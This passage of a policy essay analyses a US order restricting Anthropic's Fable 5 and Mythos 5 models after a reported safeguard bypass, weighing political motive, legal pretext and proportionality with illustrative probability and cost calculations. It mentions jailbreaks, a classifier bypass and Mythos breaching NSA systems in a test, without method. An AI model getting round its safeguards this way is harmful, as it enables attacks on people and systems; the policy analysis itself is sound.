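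The same government had removed DeepSeek from its devices within about two weeks of the release of the model that made the app popular, because of the risk to official data. It responded more slowly to an actual intrusion by an American company's agent, probably partly because it trusts an ally's companies more. But a device ban would have been the wrong remedy for the Medicare breach, because removing ChatGPT from officials' phones would not stop an agent that OpenAI runs elsewhere from attacking a government website. Rules on how developers contain their agents and report incidents would address that problem more directly, and could apply to OpenAI's rivals too.

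### How the cases compare

| Case | Public reasons | What the company had to do | Action on rivals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Yes | Meet seven published conditions, then two more | Irish action on Meta's and X's training data | Ban ended after 29 days; later fine annulled |
| DeepSeek in Italy | Yes | Comply with EU privacy law | ChatGPT banned earlier | Ban still in force in March 2026 |
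| DeepSeek in South Korea | Yes | Fix privacy policy and practices | No comparable suspension | Downloads resumed after about ten weeks |
| DeepSeek on Australian government devices | Yes, briefly | Nothing specified | Similar bans on TikTok and Kaspersky | No reported end |
| Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia | Yes | Add effective safeguards | General obscenity laws | Access restored within about three weeks |
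| Grok in Britain and the EU | Yes | Show compliance with existing duties | Cases against other platforms; new rules on deepfakes | Both open; British case narrowed |
| OpenAI in Australia | Yes | No company-specific demand reported | Tougher AI rules planned | Undecided in November 2026 |

The Italian ban on ChatGPT is the most useful comparison for the American order against Fable 5. Both were abrupt, and neither gave the company a proper hearing first. The Italian ban lasted longer, 29 days against 18, but the Italian authority published its reasons immediately and its conditions on the twelfth day. OpenAI then knew what to fix, and outsiders could debate whether the demands were fair. The Commerce Department published no such conditions for Anthropic. Secrecy might have been justified if the details would have helped attackers, but officials could still have said in general terms what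 Anthropic had to do.

A court overturned only one of these measures, the fine on OpenAI, and not on its merits.

Companies that negotiated got their services back fairly quickly, as OpenAI did in Italy, DeepSeek in South Korea and X in South-East Asia. DeepSeek denied that Italian regulators had any authority over it and stayed blocked in Italy. The cases are few and involve different laws and alleged harms, so they don't establish a rule, but the pattern resembles the American case, where OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 and received no binding order. The companies' agreement is weak evidence that the regulators' demands were justified, because a company losing customers every day has good reason to accept even an unfair demand.

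## Can the government's motive be separated from the merits of the safety claim?

Comparisons with other developers do not establish why the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5. Many people still feel sure of the motive and judge the flaw by it. Critics of the administration suspect that officials exaggerated the flaw because they disliked Anthropic, while officials discount the company's technical case because it had a product to sell. Both inferences are weak, but motive still matters when outsiders cannot see the evidence.

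### When a speaker's motive matters

A person's motive for making a claim about a model does not affect whether the claim is true. Neither Pete Hegseth's dislike of Anthropic nor Anthropic's revenue changes whether Fable 5 helped Amazon's researchers do something that weaker models could not. Rejecting a claim only because of its source is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

The safety claim can be judged apart from the government's motive if anyone can check the evidence. If Commerce had published the prompts and results, security researchers could have repeated the test regardless of who wanted it done.

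Commerce published no test results, and Amazon would not discuss its findings, so outsiders have to rely on what officials and the company say. How much a statement counts as evidence depends on how much more likely the speaker is to make it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose an official would call a flaw dangerous nine times in ten when it is dangerous, and one time in ten when it is not. His saying so then multiplies the odds that the flaw is dangerous by nine. If he has a grudge and would call the flaw dangerous nine times in ten either way, his saying so leaves the odds unchanged. A listener should not conclude that the flaw is harmless, because people with grudges also make true accusations.

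Evidence about the flaw can also be evidence about the motive. Officials who sincerely want to remove a danger usually check that it exists, while those who want an excuse have less need to. A weak factual basis therefore suggests pretext, but not strongly, because frightened people in a hurry also act on bad information.

Whether the flaw was dangerous and why the government acted are different questions, but some of the same evidence bears on both, so it is easy to count a fact twice. Someone might decide that the flaw was trivial partly because the officials were hostile, and then cite the trivial flaw as proof of their hostility. It is safer to judge the flaw on technical evidence alone before asking what the answer implies about the motive.

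The government could have made its motive matter less by explaining its safety claim. Just Security pointed out that Commerce could end speculation by publishing what the threat was, what steps would remove it, and how likely other models were to have the same weakness.

### How far to trust each side

Officials gave outsiders good reason to doubt what they said. "Everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor," one of them complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), adding that some colleagues had wanted to give the company another chance. Officials also held the politics of Anthropic's defenders against the company. According to Axios, the administration regarded a cybersecurity expert enlisted by Anthropic as a "radical Democrat". Taylor Budowich, a former deputy White House chief of staff, mocked Anthropic for relying on Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who had read Amazon's report,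 and posted a picture of her social media profile. Her politics have no bearing on whether she described the report correctly. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #3* (2026) that he had not seen anyone claim she was lying or mistaken.

The officials had access to expertise. One told Politico that they had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof" (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). Another said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that the government had also run its own tests. If so, their claim deserves more weight than a politician's hunch. But both officials were anonymous, and neither account includes results.

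Anthropic had at least as much at stake. Herrera and Nolan note that it had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed paperwork to list its shares. Admitting that its new flagship model was unsafe would have been very expensive. The company can also profit from calling a model too dangerous to release, because doing so advertises how powerful the model is. Outsiders should therefore not take its word for either the danger of Mythos or the safety of Fable 5.

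Statements are more credible when they hurt the speaker. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it disclosed that British testers had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which could only put customers off. The government's equivalent would be the praise for Fable 5's safeguards from CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing body. That praise would be very persuasive if anyone but Anthropic had reported it.

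### The charge of regulatory capture

Officials had questioned Anthropic's sincerity long before Fable 5. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when a company shapes regulation to its own advantage, for instance by persuading lawmakers to impose costs that smaller rivals cannot afford. Sacks said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

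The quarrel seems to have arisen from SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support it, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing". He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and argued that simple rules now might prevent a restrictive reaction like the one that held back nuclear power.

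Amodei answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He said Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He wrote that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard and had backed the state law only because Congress was too slow. He also pointed to revenue the company had given up by refusing to serve firms under Chinese control.

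The exemption is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 burdens startups directly, but it does not answer every form of the charge. A lab that already publishes its safety protocols loses little from a law that makes its large competitors do the same, and its reputation for caution is worth more if lawmakers think caution is important. Sacks also has an interest, since he is a venture capitalist and investors in startups tend to gain from lighter regulation.

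Even a company that wants to capture its regulators can be right about its model. Sacks came close to conceding this in June, when he treated the bypass of Fable 5 as a grave danger and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). If he argued that models had become far more dangerous since October, he would be granting that the company's warnings were at least partly correct. Anthropic shifted the other way, stressing the great danger of Mythos in April and the triviality of the bypass in June. Its two positions are consistent only if the bypass did not reach the dangerous abilities, which outsiders cannot fully check.

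Arel (2026), in *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, raises the possibility that the government penalised Anthropic for warning it about the model, though he stresses his low confidence. If other labs believe that happened, they have a reason to withhold such warnings.

### Four combinations

The merits of a safety claim and the motive for acting on it can combine in four ways.

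| | Officials acted mainly for safety | Officials acted mainly for another reason |
|---|---|---|
| **The safety claim is sound** | A justified concern. Critics can still object to the form and size of the measure. | The danger is real and somebody has to deal with it, but officials may ignore the same danger in a company they like. |
| **The safety claim is unsound** | An honest mistake. Better evidence should persuade officials to withdraw the measure. | A pretext. Better evidence will not help, because the officials did not act on evidence. |

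People on each side tend to assume either that the government's motive is honest and its safety claim is right (top left), or that the motive is improper and the claim is wrong (bottom right). If the motive is improper but the claim is right (top right), a court that struck down the measure because of its motive could leave a dangerous model on the market. If the motive is honest but the claim is wrong (bottom left), a company that accused officials of a vendetta would make them less willing to listen to the technical argument that might change their minds.

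The June order probably belongs in the bottom row, since the public evidence suggests that Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models. The unpublished tests could still move it to the top row. Its column is harder to determine.

### Readings of the June order

Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, wrote on the first night that he could not tell whether this was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery" (quoted by Mowshowitz). Timothy Lee wrote in *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic* (Understanding AI) that the administration probably had the legal power to seriously harm Anthropic, and that the big question was whether Trump wanted to. Commentators have since settled on four main explanations.

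One possible motive is political punishment. *The Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board wrote that the administration seemed either to have overreacted to Amazon's report or to have "used it as a pretext" to renew its feud. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called Anthropic a "disfavored firm" and pointed out that GPT-5.5 faced no similar controls. Mowshowitz is confident that the White House acted largely out of "ideological pettiness", because officials had more or less told reporters so. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might be an "attitude fix", after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". The security company Recorded Future (2026) considered the broader possibility that officials wanted to show the whole industry they would not tolerate resistance.

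The best objection to linking the order to the Pentagon dispute is that the White House had been repairing its relationship with Anthropic since then. Two weeks after the order, it also limited a model from OpenAI, a company it had no quarrel with. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated, but an official would say that whether or not it was true.

The government may have acted out of sincere alarm. Sacks and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, defend the order as a response to risk, and some outsiders agree that the fear was real. In *Emergency Pod*, Schneider (2026) joked that an administration that had spent two years mocking its predecessor's AI rules had "caught the AI safety bug". Loveless, an export lawyer, set out the case for stopping access first and judging the technical merits later. The journalist Garrison Lovely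 suggested that officials were learning what specialists had long taken for granted, such as that every model can be jailbroken, and reacted as most people would.

Officials had some cause for concern. Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all" of the agency's classified systems within hours in a controlled test (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems*). Recorded Future adds the strategic concern that a Chinese group with access to Mythos might use its answers to train a rival model. Mowshowitz, citing *The Verge*, replies that the worry about Chinese access came from a brief incident weeks earlier.

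Alarm about Mythos explains why officials were nervous, but not why they believed that Amazon's technique had unlocked Mythos's abilities. Commerce's technical staff did not meet Anthropic's until the Monday after the shutdown. If officials were mainly afraid of the bypass, they had good reason to hold that meeting before the shutdown, or at least to say what the NSA had found.

**Improvised policy.** *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (Axios, 2026) quotes Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research company FAR.AI, as saying that things felt "very ad hoc." Axios' sources thought the government was struggling to keep up with the technology and had hastily used a "blunt instrument" when it needed a more precise one. Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless" and blamed contested facts and clashing personalities. S&P Global reported that Representative Pramila Jayapal raised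 a similar concern about ad hoc enforcement.

This explanation fits the letter's poor drafting and enormous breadth. However, according to Axios, the administration had already threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over a foreign organisation's access to Mythos, so officials had had time to think about export controls, if not about this use of them. Improvisation also does little to explain the choice of target, because officials who make up rules as they go can still be harsher towards a company they dislike.

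Officials accused Anthropic of mishandling its response. They said it had failed to honour the June executive order and had at first refused to treat the bypass as a real problem. One told Axios that the company "came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork". Some of Anthropic's sympathisers accept part of this criticism. Mowshowitz thinks the official reason for the order was nonsense, but that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down anyway and argued afterwards, partly because a future request might be better founded. By his account, Ball also blamed both sides and thought Anthropic should have understood that the government's voluntary process was not really voluntary.

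SE Gyges (2026), in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, goes further, arguing that the company had directly asked for such an order. Days earlier, Amodei had written that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that posed unacceptable risks. But his conditions included a third-party assessment and protection against political favouritism, and neither was visible on 12 June. The executive order was also voluntary, and the agencies had not yet built the testing process that Anthropic supposedly failed to honour.

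More fundamentally, Anthropic's manner is not evidence of danger. If the bypass was dangerous, it would have been just as dangerous at a politer company until the company fixed its model, and rudeness did not make a shutdown necessary if the bypass was harmless. Refusing to repair a serious flaw would be different, because it would leave the government with fewer options. But Politico reported that Amodei asked for more time and information without promising to withdraw the model.

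A mixture of these explanations is more plausible than any one of them. Fear of Mythos can explain why officials wanted to act, and inexperience can explain the form of the order. Hostility would have mattered most on the Friday afternoon, when officials had to decide whether Amodei's objections were a technical argument or a brush-off, because people more readily give the benefit of the doubt to companies they trust.

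### An illustrative calculation

Simple probability can show how much each piece of evidence should count, though the numbers below are only illustrative. Here, "political motive" means that Commerce would not have issued the order against a developer the administration liked. The calculation starts with even odds, one to one, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the motive was political, divided by the probability if it was not.

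- **Past hostility.** If the motive was political, a history of public attacks on the company was very likely, say 90%. If it was not, such a history might still have existed by coincidence, say 30%. The ratio is 3.
- **Treatment of rivals.** Officials limited GPT-5.6 two weeks later. Say the chance of that was 40% if they had only wanted to hurt Anthropic, and 80% if they worried about all powerful models. The ratio is 1/2.
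- **Quick lifting after a fix.** Commerce withdrew the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had a new classifier. Use 40% and 80% again, for a ratio of 1/2.

Past hostility raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. The limits on GPT-5.6 lower them to 3 to 2, or 60%, and the quick lifting of restrictions lowers them to 3 to 4, or about 43%. The result depends heavily on the ratios, as two other sets of numbers show.

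| | Middle estimates | A suspicious reader | A trusting reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Past hostility | × 3 | × 5 | × 1.5 |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | × 1/2 | × 4/5 | × 1/3 |
| Quick lifting after a fix | × 1/2 | × 1 | × 1/3 |
| Final odds | 3 to 4 | 4 to 1 | 1 to 6 |
| Probability of a political motive | 43% | 80% | 14% |

Trusting and suspicious readers also interpret the lifting of the restrictions differently. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate and that agency heads gradually approved the later ones, which to a trusting reader sounds like a real technical review. A suspicious reader will answer that a government seeking leverage also lifts its restrictions once it has what it wants. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post made this argument, comparing the order to Trump's pressure on universities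 and law firms. Anthropic did make several commitments to the government before it relaunched Fable 5, so the quick lifting fits both interpretations, and its likelihood ratio may be close to 1.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given the motive, which may not be true. If officials limited GPT-5.6 and released Fable 5 partly to quiet the same critics, the two facts should count as one piece of evidence, which gives 60% instead of 43%. The result also depends on the starting odds. With the middle estimates, someone who began at 1 to 3 would end at 20%.

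The three facts don't show whether the flaw was dangerous, because none of them concerns what the bypass let Fable 5 do. A reader who was certain of a political motive would still have to test the model. The technical evidence could enter the calculation as a fourth ratio. If the flaw proved trivial, and a trivial flaw is twice as likely when officials want an excuse, the middle estimate would rise from 43% to 60%. The 60% would not be evidence that the flaw was trivial, because the calculation already assumes that it was.

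### How courts treat pretext and mixed motives

Courts face the same problem, with better access to documents. In the dispute over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, Judge Lin examined the government's motive and found retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit majority set the company's motive aside and asked "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Two Supreme Court cases show when an official's motive can defeat an otherwise reasonable measure.

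The first arose in the Commerce Department itself. Secretary Wilbur Ross decided that the 2020 census would ask everyone in the country about citizenship, and said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But the documents showed, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2019) recounts, that Ross had wanted the question since taking office. His staff looked for another agency that would ask for the data, he eventually contacted the Attorney General himself, and he adopted the voting-rights explanation late in the process.

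In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a narrow Supreme Court majority held that the department's sole stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census "seems to have been contrived", and sent the decision back to the department. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that judges should be deferential but are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free" (quoted by the legal blog Take Care). He argued that agencies must give reasons so that courts and the public can examine them, and that false reasons defeat this purpose. The administration dropped the question the following month.

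The majority faulted the agency because its stated reason was not a real one. It did not say that asking about citizenship was irrational or that officials must have pure motives, and it accepted that an agency typically has "both stated and unstated reasons for a decision" (quoted in LexisNexis, 2019). According to Mondaq, Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action "solely because it questions the sincerity" of an adequate rationale, and he predicted a "Pandora's box" of similar claims. He had a point, since political appointees make most important decisions and their opponents can nearly always find a political remark to quote.

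Lutnick's letter has a similar mismatch, because it cited foreign military intelligence while officials told reporters about a jailbreak. According to Axios' account of the models' return, Amodei called Lutnick that evening and realised that the models would have to go offline completely, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. A complete shutdown also cut off Americans, whom a rule about foreign military intelligence does not cover.

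Lutnick's use of the export rule may be pretext in the legal sense without being political punishment. The real reason could have been the jailbreak, which is also a safety concern, and he may have chosen the export rule because it was the fastest tool available. A challenger would also have trouble using the census case, because it rests on administrative law, and Congress largely exempted export controls from that law. Anthropic would probably have needed a constitutional claim such as retaliation, which would require evidence of what officials were thinking.

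The other case concerned a law against one named company. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The government justified the law as a way to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users, which has nothing to do with speech, and from secretly manipulating what those users saw, which arguably does. TikTok argued that the government could not show Congress would have passed the law because of the data collection alone.

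In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law because the concern about data was sufficient on its own. Even if the other justification was suspect, the justices concluded that Congress would have passed the law without it, since the legislative record focused overwhelmingly on data collection (LexPlug's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*). The law firm Wiggin and Dana explains that the same concern also justified naming TikTok in the law, which might otherwise have suggested that Congress was targeting a platform for the speech it carried.

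A measure with mixed motives can therefore survive if the legitimate motive alone would have been enough. For the June order, officials would have to show that they would have done the same to an equally capable and equally flawed model from a company they liked. The limits on GPT-5.6 would help them, although OpenAI received a request, not an order. The lack of a record would be a bigger problem. Congress had debated TikTok for years, while Lutnick sent his letter about a day after Jassy's call and included no supporting facts. Kessler's explanation to the House committee came a month later, and judges tend to trust reasons that officials recorded before a decision more than reasons they give afterwards.

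If the NSA or CAISI did test Amazon's technique before the letter went out, their results would be the best evidence on both questions, because they would show how dangerous the bypass was and what officials knew about it when Lutnick signed.

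## When is a restriction on one developer proportionate?

An official can act honestly on a real danger and still do more harm than good. To guard against this, judges in Britain, Canada and the EU use the proportionality test to decide whether a government had good enough reasons to limit someone's rights. American courts do not apply a test of that name, so failing it would not by itself make the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic or the Fable 5 order unlawful. It is still a useful standard for judging them, and both supply-chain statutes already include part of it by requiring officials to rule out less intrusive measures.

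### The four steps

The European versions of the test come from German administrative law. English judges also borrowed from Canada, whose Supreme Court set out the steps in a 1986 case called *Oakes*. Lord Reed restated them in 2013 in a form that the whole UK Supreme Court accepted, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013). A judge asks about each of these in turn:

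1. Legitimate aim: is the goal important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Suitability: does the measure help to achieve that goal? A logical connection is enough, and the measure need not work perfectly.
3. Necessity: could the government have used a milder measure without seriously compromising the goal?
4. Fair balance: does the likely benefit outweigh the harm to the people affected? An important goal counts for little here if the measure barely advances it.

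The necessity test is easy to misuse, because a critic can nearly always think of a milder measure. Lord Reed quoted the American justice Harry Blackmun, who wrote that a judge "would be unimaginative indeed" if he could not think of one. A milder measure therefore counts against the government only if it would have been practical and worked nearly as well. Fair balance depends on values as well as facts, so judges who apply the same four steps can still disagree about the result.

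### Two cases about a single company

The judges disagreed in the case where Lord Reed set out the steps for assessing proportionality. In October 2009 the British Treasury ordered the whole financial sector to stop doing business with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court struck the order down by five votes to four in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013).

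The majority accepted the aim of hindering a nuclear weapons programme, but held that the Treasury could not justify shutting out only one bank, because the risk came from banking in general and comparable banks posed it too. The government's reasons in court also differed from those ministers had given Parliament, and partly contradicted them. The four dissenters would have given the Treasury more latitude and thought it had good reasons for not restricting other Iranian banks.

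The court also held, by six votes to three, that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before the order took effect. A government can skip this step if it would be impractical or would defeat the measure's purpose. Neither was true here, since the bank could rearrange its affairs as easily after the order as before it. The Treasury could also have shown the bank in advance the material it later had to disclose in court. The bank's right to sue afterwards was not an adequate substitute, because the order harmed the bank immediately.

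American judges upheld a measure against a single company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told federal agencies to begin removing Kaspersky's products within 90 days, and Congress then banned the products from all federal systems. Kaspersky argued that Congress had punished it without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. A panel of the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (Tatel, 2018).

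He asked only whether the burden on Kaspersky was so disproportionate that the security reason had to be a cover for punishment. The government can pass that test much more easily than a test of proportionality, which he made clear he was not applying. The rule he applied also restrains only Congress, so Anthropic could not have used it against Hegseth or Lutnick.

Tatel nevertheless considered many of the same facts as a British judge would. Kaspersky suggested that the government could have used debarment, the normal procedure for excluding a contractor. Tatel replied that debarment stops only future contracts, so the suspect software would have stayed on government computers. He dismissed a ban with an expiry date because it would have protected federal systems less well. Kaspersky also complained that Congress had singled it out, but it could not name another product as open to exploitation.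 Tatel concluded that its Russian ties put it "in a class of its own". He stressed that the government had stopped only its own use of the software, and that everyone else could still buy it.

These two cases conflict less than their results suggest. In both, the judges looked for something that set the company apart from its competitors, and only the American judges found it. Bank Mellat also had no chance to reply, while Kaspersky had about two months to answer the department's directive.

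### The Pentagon's designation

If the Pentagon designated Anthropic to punish its criticism, as Judge Lin found, the designation had no legitimate aim and fails the first step of the proportionality test. The case is harder if the D.C. Circuit majority was right that the Pentagon wanted AI that would not refuse orders during an operation. That aim is legitimate, and removing Claude from military systems is a suitable way to pursue it.

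Hegseth's original ban went well beyond that aim, because he tried to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. A shipbuilder's use of Claude to write job advertisements cannot disrupt a military operation. Tatel's reasoning would not have supported the ban either, since it depended on other customers remaining free to buy the product.

The exclusion that remains under FASCSA is narrower because it applies to contractors only in their Defense Department work, as Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* explains. Ending the contract, the obvious milder alternative, would have stopped Anthropic's direct supply to the Pentagon. But much of the military's use of Claude ran through Palantir, so this would have left a gap much like the one Tatel saw in debarment.

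As Palantir's customer, the Pentagon could probably have closed that gap by telling the company to use another model. This would have taken more negotiation than a designation, which applies to every covered subcontract at once, but not necessarily more time. Even with the designation, the Pentagon took until October to stop using Claude, and Amodei had offered to help with the move.

It is also hard to say how Anthropic differed from other developers. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so Anthropic's case looks more like Bank Mellat's than Kaspersky's. The one clear difference was that Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" clause, and a customer can respond to that by buying from another supplier.

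The harm the surviving exclusion does to Anthropic is uncertain, because the company's estimate of billions of dollars in lost revenue covered all the February and March measures together. The exclusion alone must cost it much less. But calling a company a security risk can frighten off customers in a way that an expired contract does not, and the label itself does not make the military safer. The original ban was clearly disproportionate. The surviving exclusion is less clear-cut, but it was probably harsher than the Pentagon needed.

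### The Fable 5 order

Lutnick's stated aim was to keep the models from foreign military intelligence, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Few people would dispute that aim, but his order was less suited to it than it seems. The R Street Institute points out that nothing in the order stopped an American from asking the model a question and forwarding the answer abroad.

Anthropic closed that gap by shutting the models down for everyone, though CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive's text did not require a general shutdown. Even with the shutdown, a foreign intelligence service lost very little if Kimi K2.7 and other models could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. The suitability test is easy to meet, and the order meets it, more clearly for Mythos 5, which was better at writing exploits than its rivals.

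Lutnick had several milder options.

| Milder measure | Evidence that it was practical | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline for a repair | Anthropic had a new classifier within 18 days | Attackers could use the bypass until then |
| Sending more hacking-related requests to Opus 4.8 in the meantime | Fable 5 already did this with requests it blocked | Some disguised requests would still get through |
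| Access for approved organisations only | Lutnick allowed this for Mythos 5 on 26 June | Little; but officials could not vet Fable 5's huge public |
| A block on the countries named in the export rule | The rule that Lutnick cited covers only listed countries | Users can easily disguise their location |
| A request for voluntary limits | OpenAI agreed to one for GPT-5.6 | The company could refuse |

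Officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, as Bove notes, but that would have been a much bigger concession than the limits OpenAI accepted on GPT-5.6. No public evidence shows that officials offered Anthropic a similar compromise before they sent the letter.

The order is hardest to defend for Mythos 5. Only a few partners had the model, and Anthropic knew who they were. If officials distrusted some foreign partners, Lutnick could have exempted American partners and their foreign staff on the first evening, as he did two weeks later.

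For Fable 5, the most promising alternative was a deadline combined with a temporary fix. Anthropic could perhaps have adjusted its classifiers within hours to block more borderline requests. This would have blocked harmless requests from many more programmers, but lawyers and students could have kept using the model. Anthropic later trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique, which suggests that adjusting the existing ones might not have been enough.

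Lutnick could also have issued the same order on less burdensome terms. Tatel listed several, including an end date, conditions instead of an outright bar, and a way for the company to get the restriction lifted by correcting the problem. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice", according to the copy of the letter quoted by News Times. He did lift it after Anthropic repaired the model, but the company had to find out through negotiation what it needed to do.

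### What the shutdown cost

No one has published a full estimate of the disruption the restriction caused. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but the disruption was smaller than that figure suggests, because Anthropic kept all its other models running. Most users could switch to Opus 4.8, though its answers were somewhat worse. The loss was greater for businesses that had built products on Fable 5, such as Legion LegalTech, which sued. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer, because Anthropic restored its own services first and promised to restore the others "as quickly as possible".

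Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too, perhaps including some of the engineers best able to repair Fable 5.

The harm to security defenders, including Mythos 5's partners, matters most for fair balance because it undermines the order's purpose, while attackers who relied on other models were unaffected. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of the models had "stunted" the cyber capabilities of American allies. R Street quoted an outside researcher who had read Amazon's findings and called the order an "own goal" if its purpose was national defence.

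Some harms outlasted the shutdown, though nobody has measured them. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the order worried developers and their customers about the government's willingness to intervene. R Street, which favours free markets, argues that the order also showed the benefits of buying AI from outside the United States. France was already developing its own military AI systems comparable to Maven, according to Forecast International, so the order could at most have strengthened an existing trend.

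### The case for acting first

The government's best reply is that it could not safely wait for certainty. As Hoefer argues, officials cannot take back a dangerous capability once it has spread, so proof may arrive too late to be useful. Tatel accepted a similar argument in Kaspersky's case. Congress could not know whether the software would ever cause harm, but he wrote that lawmakers did not have to "wait patiently for those threats to cause empirically provable consequences". He weighed the probability of an intrusion together with the damage it could do.

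Officials may also have had evidence they could not publish, such as the results of the NSA's reported check of the bypass. A public description of a working bypass would help attackers use it.

Both points support the order only in part. Harm is irreversible when someone steals a model's weights, because no one can recall the copy. But Fable 5's weights stayed on servers, and Anthropic cut off all users within five hours of the letter. Attackers could have kept only the exploits and other answers they had already collected. Those might still be very damaging, but the danger grows gradually with each day of access.

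The need to keep a bypass secret from the public is a poor reason to withhold it from the company that has to repair it. Anthropic was cleared for top-secret work, yet it said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The British judges similarly said the Treasury could have shown Bank Mellat its material earlier. However, a hearing would have been riskier for Fable 5 than for a bank, because attackers could have used the model during the proceedings.

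### When is a two-week shutdown worth its cost?

A simple calculation shows how much the probability of harm matters. A shutdown is worth its cost if the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than the loss it causes. Let *p* be the probability that, without a shutdown, someone uses the model for a serious attack during those two weeks. Let *L* be the damage from such an attack and *C* the cost of the shutdown. Finally, let *s* be the share of such attacks that the shutdown would really prevent, since some attackers would simply use another model. The shutdown is worth it when

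*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*s* × *L*).

These numbers are assumptions, not estimates of the real risk. Anthropic's revenue is about $47 billion a year, or $1.8 billion every two weeks, but most of its products kept running. Suppose the shutdown cost $500 million, including lost sales, customers' lost work and delays for defenders. Suppose a serious attack would do $50 billion of damage, and the shutdown would prevent half of such attacks. The shutdown would then break even if the probability of a serious attack without it were $0.5 billion / (0.5 × $50 billion), or 2%.

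| Assumptions | Cost of shutdown | Damage from an attack | Share prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case | $0.5 billion | $50 billion | 50% | 2% |
| Officials are right that the bypass opened Mythos 5's full abilities | $0.5 billion | $100 billion | 80% | 0.6% |
| Anthropic is right that other models could do the same | $0.5 billion | $50 billion | 5% | 20% |
| Middle case with a costlier shutdown | $2 billion | $50 billion | 50% | 8% |

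The break-even probability of an attack is about thirty times higher on Anthropic's account of the bypass than on the officials', so the technical dispute matters far more than the exact cost of the shutdown. If the public evidence is right and the bypass added almost nothing to what other models offered, officials would have needed to see a one-in-five chance of a $50 billion attack within two weeks to justify the shutdown. If they had secret results showing that the bypass gave access to Mythos 5's full abilities, a chance of less than one in a hundred would have been enough.

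A shutdown can pass its break-even point and still be unnecessary, because a milder measure might do better. Suppose that sending more hacking-related requests to Opus 4.8 would have cost $50 million and prevented 40% of attacks, compared with 50% for the shutdown in the middle case. This measure pays for itself once the probability passes 0.25%. The shutdown costs $450 million more and prevents only another tenth of a $50 billion loss, so it is better only if the probability exceeds 9%. Between 0.25% and 9%, officials should choose the milder measure, even though a shutdown would also be better than doing nothing for much of that range.

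The same method can estimate the cost of waiting. In the middle case with a 5% probability of an attack, spread evenly over the 14 days, each day of delay adds about $89 million in expected damage and saves about $36 million in shutdown costs, for a net cost of about $54 million. But if a day of testing showed that the bypass was harmless, officials could avoid the other $464 million of the shutdown's cost. Waiting a day is therefore worthwhile if the chance of that result is more than about 12%.

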